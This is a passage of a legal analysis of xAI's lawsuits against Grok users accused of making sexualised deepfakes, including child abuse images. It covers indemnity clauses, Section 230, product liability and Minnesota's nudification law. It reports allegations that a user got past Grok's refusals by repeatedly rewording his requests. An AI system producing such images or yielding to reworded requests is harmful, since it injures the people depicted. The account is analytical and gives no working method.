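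Ethyl also argued that Daniel should at least pay for its own share of the fault. The court rejected that too, because an agreement to split the cost needs the same explicit wording. xAI will probably want to make a similar argument, because Harwood's alleged conduct was much worse than carelessness. Under *Ethyl*, his share of the blame would not make the clause enforceable.

The breadth of xAI's clause does not help it, because the express negligence rule exists to stop companies from using broad language to make others pay for their own negligence. A user reading the clause would expect to pay for harm they caused, but might not realize they were also promising to pay for xAI's mistakes.

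The rule also applies to legal fees, which is a serious problem for xAI because it is mainly demanding defence costs. In *Fisk Electric v. Constructors & Associates* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court held that a company without the explicit wording could not recover the cost of defending a negligence claim, even if it turned out not to have been negligent, because the rule depends on what the victim alleges. xAI could therefore defeat a family's negligence claim completely and still have no right to recover its defence costs from Bloodworth.

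The same court extended the rule to strict liability in *Houston Lighting & Power v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1994). Strict liability makes the seller of a defective product liable without proof of carelessness. So the clause probably wouldn't cover claims that Grok's design was defective, either.

That leaves claims that don't depend on xAI's own fault, such as a claim that xAI is liable for something only the user did. Victims have little reason to rely on these, because they want to show that xAI itself did something wrong. The more successfully they show that, the less xAI can recover from the user.

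xAI's October terms make the gap more obvious. The section limiting what xAI owes to users now names both negligence and strict liability, in capital letters. The indemnification clause directly above it names neither. xAI updated these terms three months after suing Harwood, so its lawyers had an opportunity to add the words. They may have left the clause alone because a change could look like an admission that the old wording was inadequate.

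### Could a user have noticed the clause?

Texas also requires a clause that shifts the cost of negligence to be conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person would notice it. Capitals, contrasting type or a different colour can make a clause conspicuous. In *Dresser Industries v. Page Petroleum* (1993), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce terms that were on the back of a work order, in the same type as everything around them.

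xAI told the Texas court that its clause is "clear and conspicuous", perhaps with *Dresser* in mind. In the April terms, the clause has its own heading, but its text is in ordinary type between two sections written largely in capitals. It is the paragraph that could cost a user the most, and it looks less important than its neighbours. A judge might still accept the heading as sufficient, and the version that applied to Harwood may have looked different.

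A user who knew about the clause has a weaker objection. The Texas Supreme Court has said that actual knowledge can replace fair notice, but some lower courts have held that it only excuses a clause that is hard to notice, not one that lacks the required wording. xAI would also have to prove that Harwood knew about the clause, and people who open accounts under false names probably don't read the terms more often than other users.

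If Harwood never responds to the suit, the judge could still apply the express negligence rule, because the court in *Fisk* treated it as a rule for interpreting contracts rather than a defence that the other side has to raise.

xAI might do better to avoid the clause altogether. It could argue that its legal bills are simply a loss caused by Harwood's breach of the acceptable use policy, like any other contract damages. It was certainly foreseeable that someone whose picture he sexualised might sue. But Texas courts disagree about whether a party can recover the cost of litigation against somebody else in this way, and a judge could see the argument as an attempt to get round *Ethyl*.

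### Deliberate wrongdoing

Adding the word "negligence" to the contract would not guarantee that xAI could make a user pay. The teenagers suing in San José accuse xAI of knowingly producing, possessing and distributing CSAM. Courts are very reluctant to let anyone pass on the cost of their own deliberate wrongdoing, even when a contract allows it, because that would remove much of the incentive to obey the law.

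In *Zachry Construction v. Port of Houston Authority* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to let a contract term protect the port from liability for deliberately interfering with a contractor's work. The term limited liability rather than providing an indemnity, but the court's reasoning applies to indemnities too. *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969) is a closer comparison. In that case, a federal appeals court in New York refused to let a firm that had knowingly helped sell shares with misleading documents collect an indemnity from the company that issued the shares. The firm had broken a federal law meant to protect the public, and an indemnity would have weakened that law. A judge could easily apply the same reasoning to federal law on child exploitation.

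This objection is strongest if a court finds that xAI acted knowingly. If xAI won, it would be asking the user to cover the cost of defending against a false accusation, which is a much more sympathetic request. It is unclear whether a Texas court would grant that request under a clause this general.

### Is the clause too unfair to enforce?

A court can also refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided. In Texas, a contract isn't unconscionable just because it is a standard form that the customer can't negotiate. The judge has to look at the terms and the circumstances when the parties made the contract.

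xAI's terms are certainly lopsided. A user's duty to indemnify has no upper limit, while the April terms cap what xAI owes the user at $100 or whatever the user has paid, whichever is greater. Users must sue in Texas, but since November 2025 xAI has reserved the right to sue them where they live, according to Visualping. Children can use Grok from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, and the October terms make parents responsible for all of a child's use. A parent could therefore face a claim for xAI's legal costs because of something a teenager did to a classmate's photograph.

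xAI doesn't impose the clause everywhere. The April terms exempt consumers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the law on unfair consumer terms is stricter. So xAI could not use those terms to charge a British user for the cost of defending Asato's claim in London.

Harwood is poorly placed to make the fairness argument, since the allegations against him are much worse than anything an ordinary user would do. That shouldn't matter in principle, because fairness is judged as of when he made the bargain. But a judge may prefer to leave the question open and rely on the express negligence rule, which can be applied without sympathy for the user.

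### Can a court decide before any victim sues?

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, not hypothetical ones. A dispute that depends too much on future events is not yet "ripe". For declaratory judgments, the Supreme Court asked in *MedImmune v. Genentech* (2007) whether the disagreement was immediate and real enough to justify a ruling.

This is a serious obstacle to xAI's claim against Harwood. Techdirt found no indication by 21 July that his alleged victims had taken legal action against xAI, and no later report appears to connect a suit to him. He would owe nothing under the clause unless one of them learned of the images and brought a claim against xAI that the clause covers. A specific threat, such as a letter from a victim's lawyer, might make the dispute real, but a general fear of lawsuits probably would not.

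xAI can point out that the risk could last for decades. In 2022 Congress removed the time limit for new claims under Masha's Law, so someone whose childhood photograph Harwood allegedly used could sue long after his criminal case ends. That explains why xAI might want certainty now. It also shows how little anyone knows about the claims that xAI is asking the court to rule on.

xAI would lose little by waiting to sue Harwood. In *Ingersoll-Rand v. Valero Energy* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that this kind of indemnity claim does not mature until the liability is fixed and certain, so the time limit for suing him would not start until then. xAI's best reason for suing early is that he may have less money later.

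Bloodworth's case is different because the first Arkansas family had almost certainly sued xAI before xAI sued him. Courts often rule separately on the duty to defend and the duty to pay damages. A judge could decide now whether Bloodworth must cover xAI's costs of fighting that family's suit, and wait to decide whether he must pay any damages until the family wins or settles.

As a result, the Bloodworth suit is more likely than Harwood's to produce a ruling on what the clause covers. That may not help xAI, because a ruling for Bloodworth under *Ethyl* would give every other user an argument to copy, whereas dismissing Harwood's case as unripe would leave the clause untested.

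### A hypothetical example

Suppose a jury orders xAI to pay a victim $300,000, and xAI has spent $200,000 on its defence. The user who made the images has $40,000 that creditors can reach. These invented figures leave out the cost of suing the user.

| What the clause covers | User owes xAI | xAI collects | xAI still bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages and defence costs | $500,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
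| Defence costs only | $200,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| $30,000 of the defence costs | $30,000 | $30,000 | $470,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |

xAI would be $40,000 better off with a complete victory than with a complete defeat, which is 8% of its bill. Whether the clause covers damages makes no difference, because the defence costs alone exceed what the user has. In the third row, a court has allowed only the fees for a claim that did not depend on xAI's own fault, which is roughly what might survive under Texas law.

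Even $40,000 is optimistic, because other victims might get to the same assets first and the user might declare bankruptcy. Bankruptcy could wipe out the debt unless the court found that it came from a wilful and malicious injury. If xAI spent more than $40,000 on the suit against the user, it would lose money even if it won.

If a wealthier user had $1 million available, a fully enforceable clause would save xAI the whole $500,000, so the legal questions would matter a great deal. Nothing in the reports suggests that Harwood or Bloodworth has that much money.

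### What else could xAI gain?

xAI is unlikely to recover much money from these suits, so it probably has other reasons for filing them. Its stated reason is enforcement. In the Harwood complaint, it promises to "pursue civil accountability against bad actors", and a bill for hundreds of thousands of dollars is a bigger threat than a closed account. But xAI has been very selective about whom it sues. It says its reports to NCMEC led to at least 244 arrests in 2026, yet the press has reported suits against only two users accused of making child sexual abuse images.

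Publicity is a more convincing explanation for the Harwood suit. Tech Brew called the suit a way for xAI to show that it was doing something about the problem. The complaint includes much that a contract claim doesn't need, such as Musk's January warning and the fact that xAI had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026. The Next Web noted that xAI had not published such enforcement figures before. Masnick also saw the suit as an attempt to influence the story before it got worse.

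Publicity is a less convincing explanation for the Bloodworth suit, which went largely unnoticed for about a month. The Arkansas families' lawsuits are the more likely motive.

xAI continues to deny that it is responsible for what users make. In November it filed its defence to Asato's claim and denied liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). Suing the users supports that position, because it would be awkward to tell a jury that Bloodworth was to blame if xAI had never tried to hold him to account.

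xAI could also use its demand for legal costs in a settlement, by offering to drop a debt the user can't pay in return for a sworn account of how he got round the safeguards. That account might help xAI against the families far more than $40,000 would. But a user facing criminal charges would be foolish to give it before his trial, and the families' lawyers would tell the jury in their own case that xAI had dropped the debt in exchange.

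## Who is liable in law for an image that Grok makes at a user's request?

In most US states, a court can hold both the user and xAI liable for the same image. The case against the user is simpler, because the user asked for the image and usually knew whether the person in it had agreed. A victim who sues xAI must first overcome Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided. She must then show that xAI did something wrong, such as selling a badly designed product, and that the user's crime does not relieve xAI of liability. No court is known to have decided any of these questions about Grok's images.

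### Two accounts of who made the picture

xAI's complaint against Harwood calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The best version of this argument starts with what the user knows. The user chooses the photograph and knows who is in it, roughly how old she is and whether she agreed. Grok knows little about any of this beyond what the photograph shows and what the user says, which may be a lie. Grok also has many lawful uses, and xAI's rules forbid this one. If someone made the same picture by hand in a photo editor, few people would think of suing the company that sold the software.

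The plaintiffs respond that Grok differs from a photo editor, which leaves the work to the person using it. A Grok user contributes an innocent photograph and perhaps one sentence. xAI's model generates all the sexual content on xAI's servers, and on X the company's own account published the result. xAI also trained the model and decided what it would refuse. The March complaint in San José alleges that xAI, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, "has made explicit content part of Grok's DNA", according to Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026).

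Both descriptions can be accurate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" for their tools, "but tool users do as well" (quoted in Marcus, *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*). American law generally holds both responsible, though Section 230 could still block lawsuits against xAI.

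### Does Section 230 cover an image the service generated?

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". To get this protection, a company must show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information. Mondaq takes that test from a Massachusetts ruling against Meta. xAI can probably show that it runs an online service, but showing that someone else provided the information is a serious problem.

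Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing a piece of information counts as an information content provider, so one image can have two providers. xAI could prove that a user was responsible for an image and still lose its protection if xAI was partly responsible too.

The leading case on partial responsibility is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people looking for shared housing and made them answer questions about characteristics such as sex and sexual orientation, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court ruled that a website helps develop unlawful content if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful, and that Roommates.com had done so by requiring those answers. The company kept its protection for an open box where users could write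 whatever they liked.

xAI's phrase "neutral tool" gets its legal force from the same ruling. The judges said that a search engine does not contribute to discrimination when someone searches for a "white roommate", an example that ABA Journal's *En Banc Court Puts Roommates.com on the Hook in Fair Housing Suit* quotes. xAI can argue that Grok's prompt box is just as open. But the victims are suing over what Grok produced, while a search engine only finds things other people made.

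Another example in the ruling fits Grok better. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection. It loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a man did not steal a painting, because the edit created the libel. Undressing someone in a photograph is more like deleting "not" than correcting spelling. xAI's best reply is that Grok's user asked for the edit, while the website in the example made its edit without being asked.

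The 2026 ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* weakens that reply. Investors said that scammers had used Meta's generative AI to write and illustrate fraudulent share advertisements. Judge Richard Seeborg, who sits in the federal district hearing the San José cases, accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording "without the inspiration from the scammers", but he called it "still the creation of Meta" and refused to apply Section 230. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) reads the decision as leaving little protection for anything new that a model generates.

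Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and he held that Section 230 protects Meta from liability for this. The same distinction could apply to the claims over Grok. X can probably still rely on Section 230 when a user reposts a Grok image, but its position is much weaker for the original post from Grok's account. Villanueva's *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (2026) similarly distinguishes users' posts from Grok's written answers, citing an appeals court that examined each claim and each piece of information separately.

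*Bouck* is only one trial judge's decision, and Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case on other grounds. The investors had got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped make the false statements, but a federal securities statute bars state-law claims of that kind. Goldman describes this as a familiar pattern in which the theory that overcomes Section 230 later defeats the case.

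### What legal scholars think

Most published opinion favours the plaintiffs on Section 230. Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) reported during the New Year surge that many legal scholars say the statute shouldn't cover a chatbot's output, because the company is producing the speech. Ron Wyden, the Oregon senator who co-wrote the statute, says it does not protect chatbots like Grok, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*. His co-author, the former congressman Chris Cox, takes the same view of generative AI, Reason reports. Their views help the plaintiffs but don't settle the question, because courts interpret the words that Congress passed rather than what its members say decades later.

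GZERO Media reports an opposing argument from the lawyer Jess Miers, that a model's output depends on the user's instructions. That is true of Grok, but it shows only that the user is one of the providers. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* argues that neither the user nor the chatbot is the sole speaker. Because the definition of a provider includes people who are only partly responsible for the content, shared authorship should be enough to remove Section 230's protection.

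The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* raises the harder objection that nobody fits the definition well. The user did not control the output, the developer did not choose the specific response, and the model is not a legal person. But companies are routinely responsible for what their automated systems do, and a rule under which an image has no author would be hard to defend.

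xAI could also say that the content really came from the people whose pictures it used for training. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner thinks this kind of argument is difficult to sustain when the model produces something new instead of reproducing a particular source. An invented body attached to a real woman's face is clearly new.

xAI can draw a little support from a failed Senate bill. Senator Josh Hawley proposed stating expressly that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but another senator blocked the bill. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that Hawley acted because courts have tended to extend Section 230 as far as they can. However, a failed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because its sponsor may only have wanted to remove doubt.

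### Claims about design rather than content

A plaintiff can also avoid Section 230 by suing over something other than publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men died in a high-speed car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents said the filter encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the claim concerned Snap's design of a product and did not depend on anything another user had posted.

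Victims of Grok's images can use only part of this argument, because their injury comes from the image itself, while the filter would have been dangerous even if nobody had ever seen the resulting picture. They are safer arguing both that xAI helped create the image and that it designed Grok badly.

Section 230 can defeat a design claim when the company only stores other people's files, as a July 2026 ruling shows. Abuse survivors had sued Apple for failing to scan iCloud for CSAM. Judge Wise, who later ruled against xAI over its sign-up page, dismissed their claims despite the "profound cruelty" they had endured, according to *Apple defeats CSAM claims as US judge says Section 230 bars complaint* (Swift, 2026). Apple's general knowledge of the problem made no difference, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Goldman's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*.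 xAI may cite the case against any claim that it should have detected abuse sooner. Plaintiffs could reply that Grok allegedly made illegal images from lawful photographs that users uploaded, whereas the files Apple stored were already illegal.

Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal prosecutions, but it can block a civil suit over the same crime. In *Doe v. Bates* (2006), a federal court in Texas applied it to a family's claim against Yahoo over CSAM that members of an online group had shared. The Tennessee teenagers therefore still have to show that xAI helped create the images, even though they are suing under child exploitation laws.

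In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that it did not yet have the power to hear Meta's appeal after a judge refused to dismiss claims on the basis of Section 230. The ruling made losing on Section 230 early in a case more expensive for companies. If the San José judge rejects xAI's Section 230 defence, xAI will probably have to hand over internal records about Grok's safeguards before it can ask a higher court to disagree.

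### Is Grok a product?

If the victims win on Section 230, that only lets their case continue. Many of their claims come from product liability law, which developed around physical objects like cars and ladders, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a product claim by people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because it held that the information in a book is not a product.

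The plaintiffs' argument against a Section 230 defense could weaken their product liability claims. They say that xAI created the image, but an image is a form of expression, and xAI can reply that product liability law doesn't cover expression.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) suggests one way to hold an AI company liable. A mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. A Florida federal judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its defects rather than the ideas expressed in it. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) explains that she also found the company plausibly owed users a duty of care because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

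The defect in Grok would be something like a missing check on uploaded photographs or the automatic posting of edits. Most victims were not using Grok when it harmed them, but that is not a serious obstacle to a product claim. California's Supreme Court allowed bystanders to bring such claims in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), partly because they have no chance to inspect the product or avoid it.

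### What would prove a design defect?

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Someone using the product to do harm does not by itself prove a defect. New York courts weigh the product's usefulness against its danger, and Baldocchi applies this test to St. Clair's claim in *Defective by Design*. In California, once a victim shows that the design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

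Plaintiffs face a harder test in Texas, where they must prove that a safer alternative design existed, that it was technically and economically feasible, and that it would have prevented or significantly reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. A version of Grok that never produced nudity might fail the last requirement, because xAI was selling nudity to adults.

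A narrower alternative is easier to defend, and xAI had already built one. When testers tried Grok Imagine in August 2025, the Spicy setting was not available for uploaded photographs of real people. Musk wrote in a post on 14 January 2026 that Grok was supposed to allow upper body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If Grok was never meant to undress real people, preventing it from doing so would hardly make it less useful.

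xAI could answer that no filter reliably distinguishes a real woman from an invented one. That has some force for a picture the user describes in words, but much less when the user uploads a photograph and asks Grok to alter it.

The federal rules of evidence also limit how plaintiffs can use the January restrictions. They can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements. This rule could apply to the three X users in San José, who say Grok altered their photographs before the restrictions. If the Arkansas family's complaint is right, the images of their daughter date from April, so the rule should not stop them from asking why measures available on X in January did not protect her in the app or on the website.

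Baldocchi concludes that deepfake technology as a whole may be defective. Victims do not need a claim this broad, and it would be much harder to prove. Film studios and ordinary people have legitimate uses for software that alters faces, and some competitors have better safeguards, which suggests that the problem lies in particular design choices.

Even a clear defect may not make xAI liable in Texas if the only injury is emotional. In *Boyles v. Kerr* (1993), a man had secretly filmed himself having sex with a woman and shown the tape to friends. The Texas Supreme Court held that she could not recover for negligently caused emotional distress, because Texas recognises no general duty to avoid causing such distress. A victim can still recover for distress if the defendant breached some other duty, such as the duty to respect her privacy. But *Boyles* threatens a negligence claim against xAI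 and gives the company another reason to prefer Texas law.

### Does the user's crime excuse xAI?

A defendant is normally liable only if its conduct helped cause a foreseeable injury. Someone else's crime can break this causal link, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Nixon v. Mr. Property Management* (1985), a man raped a ten-year-old girl in a vacant apartment that the owner had allegedly left unsecured. The Texas Supreme Court let her case against the property manager go to trial because a jury could find that the manager should have foreseen such a crime.

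xAI would find it difficult to say that nobody could have predicted what users did. Its acceptable use policy forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", and companies don't usually ban things they have never thought of. The policy also shows that xAI took some care, so it helps both sides. xAI might claim to have been surprised in the last week of December 2025, but not in April 2026.

xAI's better argument is that foreseeing some abuse among millions of users is different from being responsible for each case of it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to hold Twitter liable for a terrorist attack because the group behind it had used the site. Crowell & Moring describes the court as treating Twitter's algorithm as a passive "pipe" that was indifferent to what it carried. But *Taamneh* was about knowingly assisting a terrorist attack, not about negligence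 or product design. Grok also did more than a pipe does, because it produced the harmful thing itself.

A victim must still show that the flaw she alleges caused her own injury. An account-level limit that would have stopped a user who tried fifty prompts might not have stopped one who succeeded on the first. xAI can't escape liability simply by saying that the user would have gone to another service, but it can argue that the safeguard she wanted would not have prevented her injury. The records of each user's prompts will therefore be important evidence.

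### How Texas would divide $1 million

Under the Texas proportionate responsibility statute, a jury assigns a percentage of the fault to each person who contributed to the harm. A defendant with 50% or less generally pays only its own share. If a defendant has more than 50%, the victim can collect the entire amount from that defendant, who may then try to recover from the others whatever it paid beyond its share.

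In an invented example, a jury finds that a victim suffered $1 million in damage. She has sued both xAI and the user, nobody else was at fault, and the user has only $40,000 that creditors can collect.

| | xAI 30%, user 70% | xAI 55%, user 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Most the victim can collect from xAI | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Most the user legally owes her | $1,000,000 | $450,000 |
| What the user can actually pay | $40,000 | $40,000 |
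| What the victim receives in total | $340,000 | $1,000,000 |
| What xAI finally bears | $300,000 | $960,000 |

In the second case, the victim collects everything from xAI. The statute then gives xAI a right to recover $450,000 from the user, regardless of its terms of service, but xAI gets only $40,000. Raising xAI's share of the fault by 25 percentage points has more than tripled its cost. At exactly 50%, it would have owed $500,000.

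The most important argument at trial may therefore be over whether xAI's share of responsibility exceeds 50%. Jurors comparing a company's carelessness with deliberate child abuse may well blame the abuser more, even if they are angry with xAI. How a victim names the defendants could also matter. If the jury assigns 30% to xAI and 25% to X Corp., neither exceeds the threshold, although Musk's companies are together responsible for 55%.

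Under one of the statute's exceptions, a defendant below the threshold can still owe the full damages if it specifically intended harm and acted with someone else to commit certain crimes, including sexual assault and injury to a child. That probably would not describe a company selling subscriptions to a stranger. A separate Texas law makes anyone who knowingly profits from a human trafficking venture liable for the full damages, but a victim would first have to prove that xAI had joined such a venture. The percentages do not limit punitive damages, and they do not automatically apply to federal claims such as those under Masha's Law.

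Other states divide damages differently. California makes each defendant liable for all of the victim's financial losses but only its own share of emotional harm. If $200,000 of the $1 million were for therapy and lost wages, a negligent xAI with 30% of the fault would owe that $200,000 plus 30% of the other $800,000, or $440,000. Arkansas generally limits defendants to their own share. In *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), Tennessee's Supreme Court held that a doctor who negligently failed to prevent a psychiatric patient from attacking a nurse could not reduce his liability by pointing to the patient's fault.

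If Asato proved her claim against xAI, English law would normally let her recover all her damages from the company, even if users were also liable for the same damage. xAI and those users would then settle their shares among themselves. England has no Section 230, only a narrower protection for companies that host information supplied by users. Stanciuc thinks the case depends on whether the user or the company made the image, but Asato's data protection claim may not depend on that.

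A German ruling gives some idea of how a European court might treat authorship. The Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries because it considered the summaries Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*. The ruling does not bind an English court, and it concerned false claims that no user had requested.

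### Do the suits against users help xAI's defence?

xAI could have blamed Harwood and Bloodworth without suing them, because Texas lets a defendant ask the jury to assign fault to a person who is not part of the case, sometimes even an unidentified criminal. Suing them gives xAI the power to demand evidence, subject to the users' right to remain silent. It might learn that a user lied about a subject's age or made some of the pictures with another company's software.

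The suits against users are also consistent with the company's other statements. When Virginia and Oregon sued in November, X's safety team responded that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, Popular AI reported.

xAI's allegations against Harwood, which present him as the culprit, also create a difficulty for the company. It alleges that Grok repeatedly refused his requests and that he kept sending altered versions. Each refusal suggests that xAI's system had detected what he was asking for, yet the company apparently let him go on asking for ten weeks. It may have suspended one of his two accounts during that time, which would explain why he had a second. If it did not, his victims could propose an obvious safer design that locks an account after several refused requests for sexual images of children, which few lawful users would ever notice.

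It is hard to say whether those refusals mean that xAI "knew" what Harwood was doing, because perhaps no employee saw them at the time. In *Bouck*, Meta argued that no human had noticed the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman criticises him for dealing too quickly with the question of when what a machine detects counts as its owner's knowledge. Goldman is right that this question needs more careful treatment, especially for the victims' claims under criminal statutes that require knowledge. For a negligence claim, it may be enough that xAI should have known.

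The word "neutral" also doesn't fit the complaint, which describes a system with built-in safeguards that screens requests and rejects some of them. xAI evidently controls much of what Grok will do. A company doesn't lose Section 230 protection merely by moderating content, but in a product liability case the safeguards show that xAI recognised the danger and could act on it. xAI says it made 73,604 reports to NCMEC in 2026, which The Next Web calls evidence both of a working filter and of how much there was to filter.

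xAI's answer is that the law requires reasonable care, not perfection. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) gives it some support. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT made false statements about a man, partly because the company had worked extensively to reduce such errors. The court also relied on warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, which would not help xAI in the same way. A sexual picture can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows that it is fake.

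The number of refusals may decide who benefits from the Harwood complaint. A jury could reasonably put most of the blame on Harwood if he needed hundreds of attempts to get one image, but if he needed only three, his "misleading prompts" would look like ordinary use of a product with weak safeguards. xAI presumably has the records and has chosen not to specify how many refusals it means by "numerous".

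Mike Masnick, who criticised the Harwood suit in Techdirt, is an unusual opponent for xAI because he strongly supports Section 230. He thinks its purpose is to place liability on the person who broke the law, and he has criticised *Lemmon* for weakening it. In Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, he called the August ruling on Meta's appeal "a huge deal" because the statute's main benefit was ending bad cases before they became expensive. Yet it feels "very wrong" to him for xAI to make one user pay for some of the consequences when Musk had promoted this kind of use and xAI's product made the abuse easy.

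xAI could reply that Masnick can't have it both ways: if users are responsible for what they do, it should be able to sue them. But his two positions are compatible. Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's content, and it has never said that a company bears no responsibility for its own. A user's guilt is a good reason to make the user pay, but it does not show that xAI was careful.

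*Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), a law journal article published before the New Year surge, argues that product liability suits are better than pursuing each person who misuses AI, because filters and guardrails can stop the harm at its source. This is persuasive about prevention, since xAI can change Grok for everyone and a judgment against one user does not change the software. The argument is less persuasive as advice to an individual victim. Her claim against the user avoids the disputes over Section 230 and product design, but he may have no money. xAI can pay damages, but proving that it is liable may take her years.

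## What do governments and regulators require of xAI?

Governments can order xAI to prevent or remove sexual images without waiting for a victim to sue, and blaming the user is seldom a defence. Minnesota has gone furthest by banning tools that "nudify" real people, though a federal appeals court paused the ban in October 2026 while xAI challenges it. The federal Take It Down Act is narrower and mainly requires platforms such as X to remove images that have already been published. In Europe, regulators have investigated how X handled the risks of adding Grok, and a Dutch court has ordered xAI to stop producing such images in the Netherlands.

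### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, or doing it for them. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and covers only conduct from that date, so it does not apply to the New Year images or those that Harwood and Bloodworth allegedly made.

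Under Minnesota's nudification law, a picture counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part that the original did not, realistically enough that a reasonable person would think it belonged to the person pictured. The definition of intimate parts comes from the state's sexual assault law and includes the buttocks and inner thigh. A fake bikini picture can therefore break the nudification law without showing any nudity. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office accepts this in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), where it distinguishes a swimmer who chooses to be photographed in a Speedo from a clothed person whom software puts in one.

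The owner of the tool can be liable without knowing about the picture or intending it. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, so 2,000 pictures could theoretically cost $1 billion. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If she lives in Minnesota, she can file in her home county instead of the Texas courts that xAI prefers.

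The law exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, such as conventional photo editors. The user must apply that skill to shaping the picture. xAI might argue that Grok is exempt because only a skilled user could get past its safeguards, but rewording a refused request hardly qualifies as that kind of skill.

Minnesota was reacting to more than Grok. Three women testified to a House committee in February that a man they trusted had nudified pictures of them and dozens of others. One of the three had learned of it in June 2024, before Grok Imagine existed. The bill then passed with only one vote against it across both chambers.

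### The arguments over free speech

xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It accepts that Minnesota may act against people who distribute fake nude images without consent. Its objection, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech*, is that the ban also covers pictures whose subjects agreed to them, or even made them themselves, and body parts that people routinely show in public. The law also gives a company no credit for trying in good faith to stop users.

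The last point is probably xAI's best practical argument. No filter catches everything, and a company that risks $500,000 for each failure may decide to switch off image editing altogether. Ellison's lawyers reply that xAI has said it can disable the editing feature selectively. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Grok had changed in the state before the judge ruled in September. This shows that xAI can turn off features state by state, but not that it can block only the illegal pictures.

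The state's answers on satire and consent are weaker. The state says the law doesn't restrict parody because it covers only realistic images, but a picture of a shirtless politician can be both realistic and satirical. The state also suggests that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself could take a photograph, which doesn't explain why she may not use Grok. A better answer would be that Grok can't reliably check who has consented.

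These examples may not be enough, because xAI is challenging the whole law before the state has applied it to anyone. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), xAI has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. Many applications are clearly constitutional, since the First Amendment does not protect CSAM made from a real child's photograph. The state objects that xAI has offered a few examples of protected pictures but no figures on how common they are.

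xAI did offer figures on enforcement, including its reports to NCMEC, but Minnesota treats them as evidence that the existing laws are not working. That is hard to judge without knowing how many reports concerned images that Grok actually generated, rather than uploads or requests it blocked.

Ellison's lawyers also cited xAI's lawsuits against users. A company can sometimes challenge a law to protect other people's free speech, but its interests have to match theirs. The state argues that xAI cannot represent users who nudify people because it bans and even sues them for doing so. This argument is persuasive for users accused of the same conduct as Harwood, but less so for satirists or consenting adults, whose pictures xAI might be willing to allow.

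### Whose speech is a Grok image?

The state says xAI has no speech of its own at stake because Grok is a tool, and selling a tool is conduct, not speech. It points out that xAI itself calls Grok a tool and refers to images "that users create". xAI can't easily dispute this description, because it makes the same claims in its lawsuits against users.

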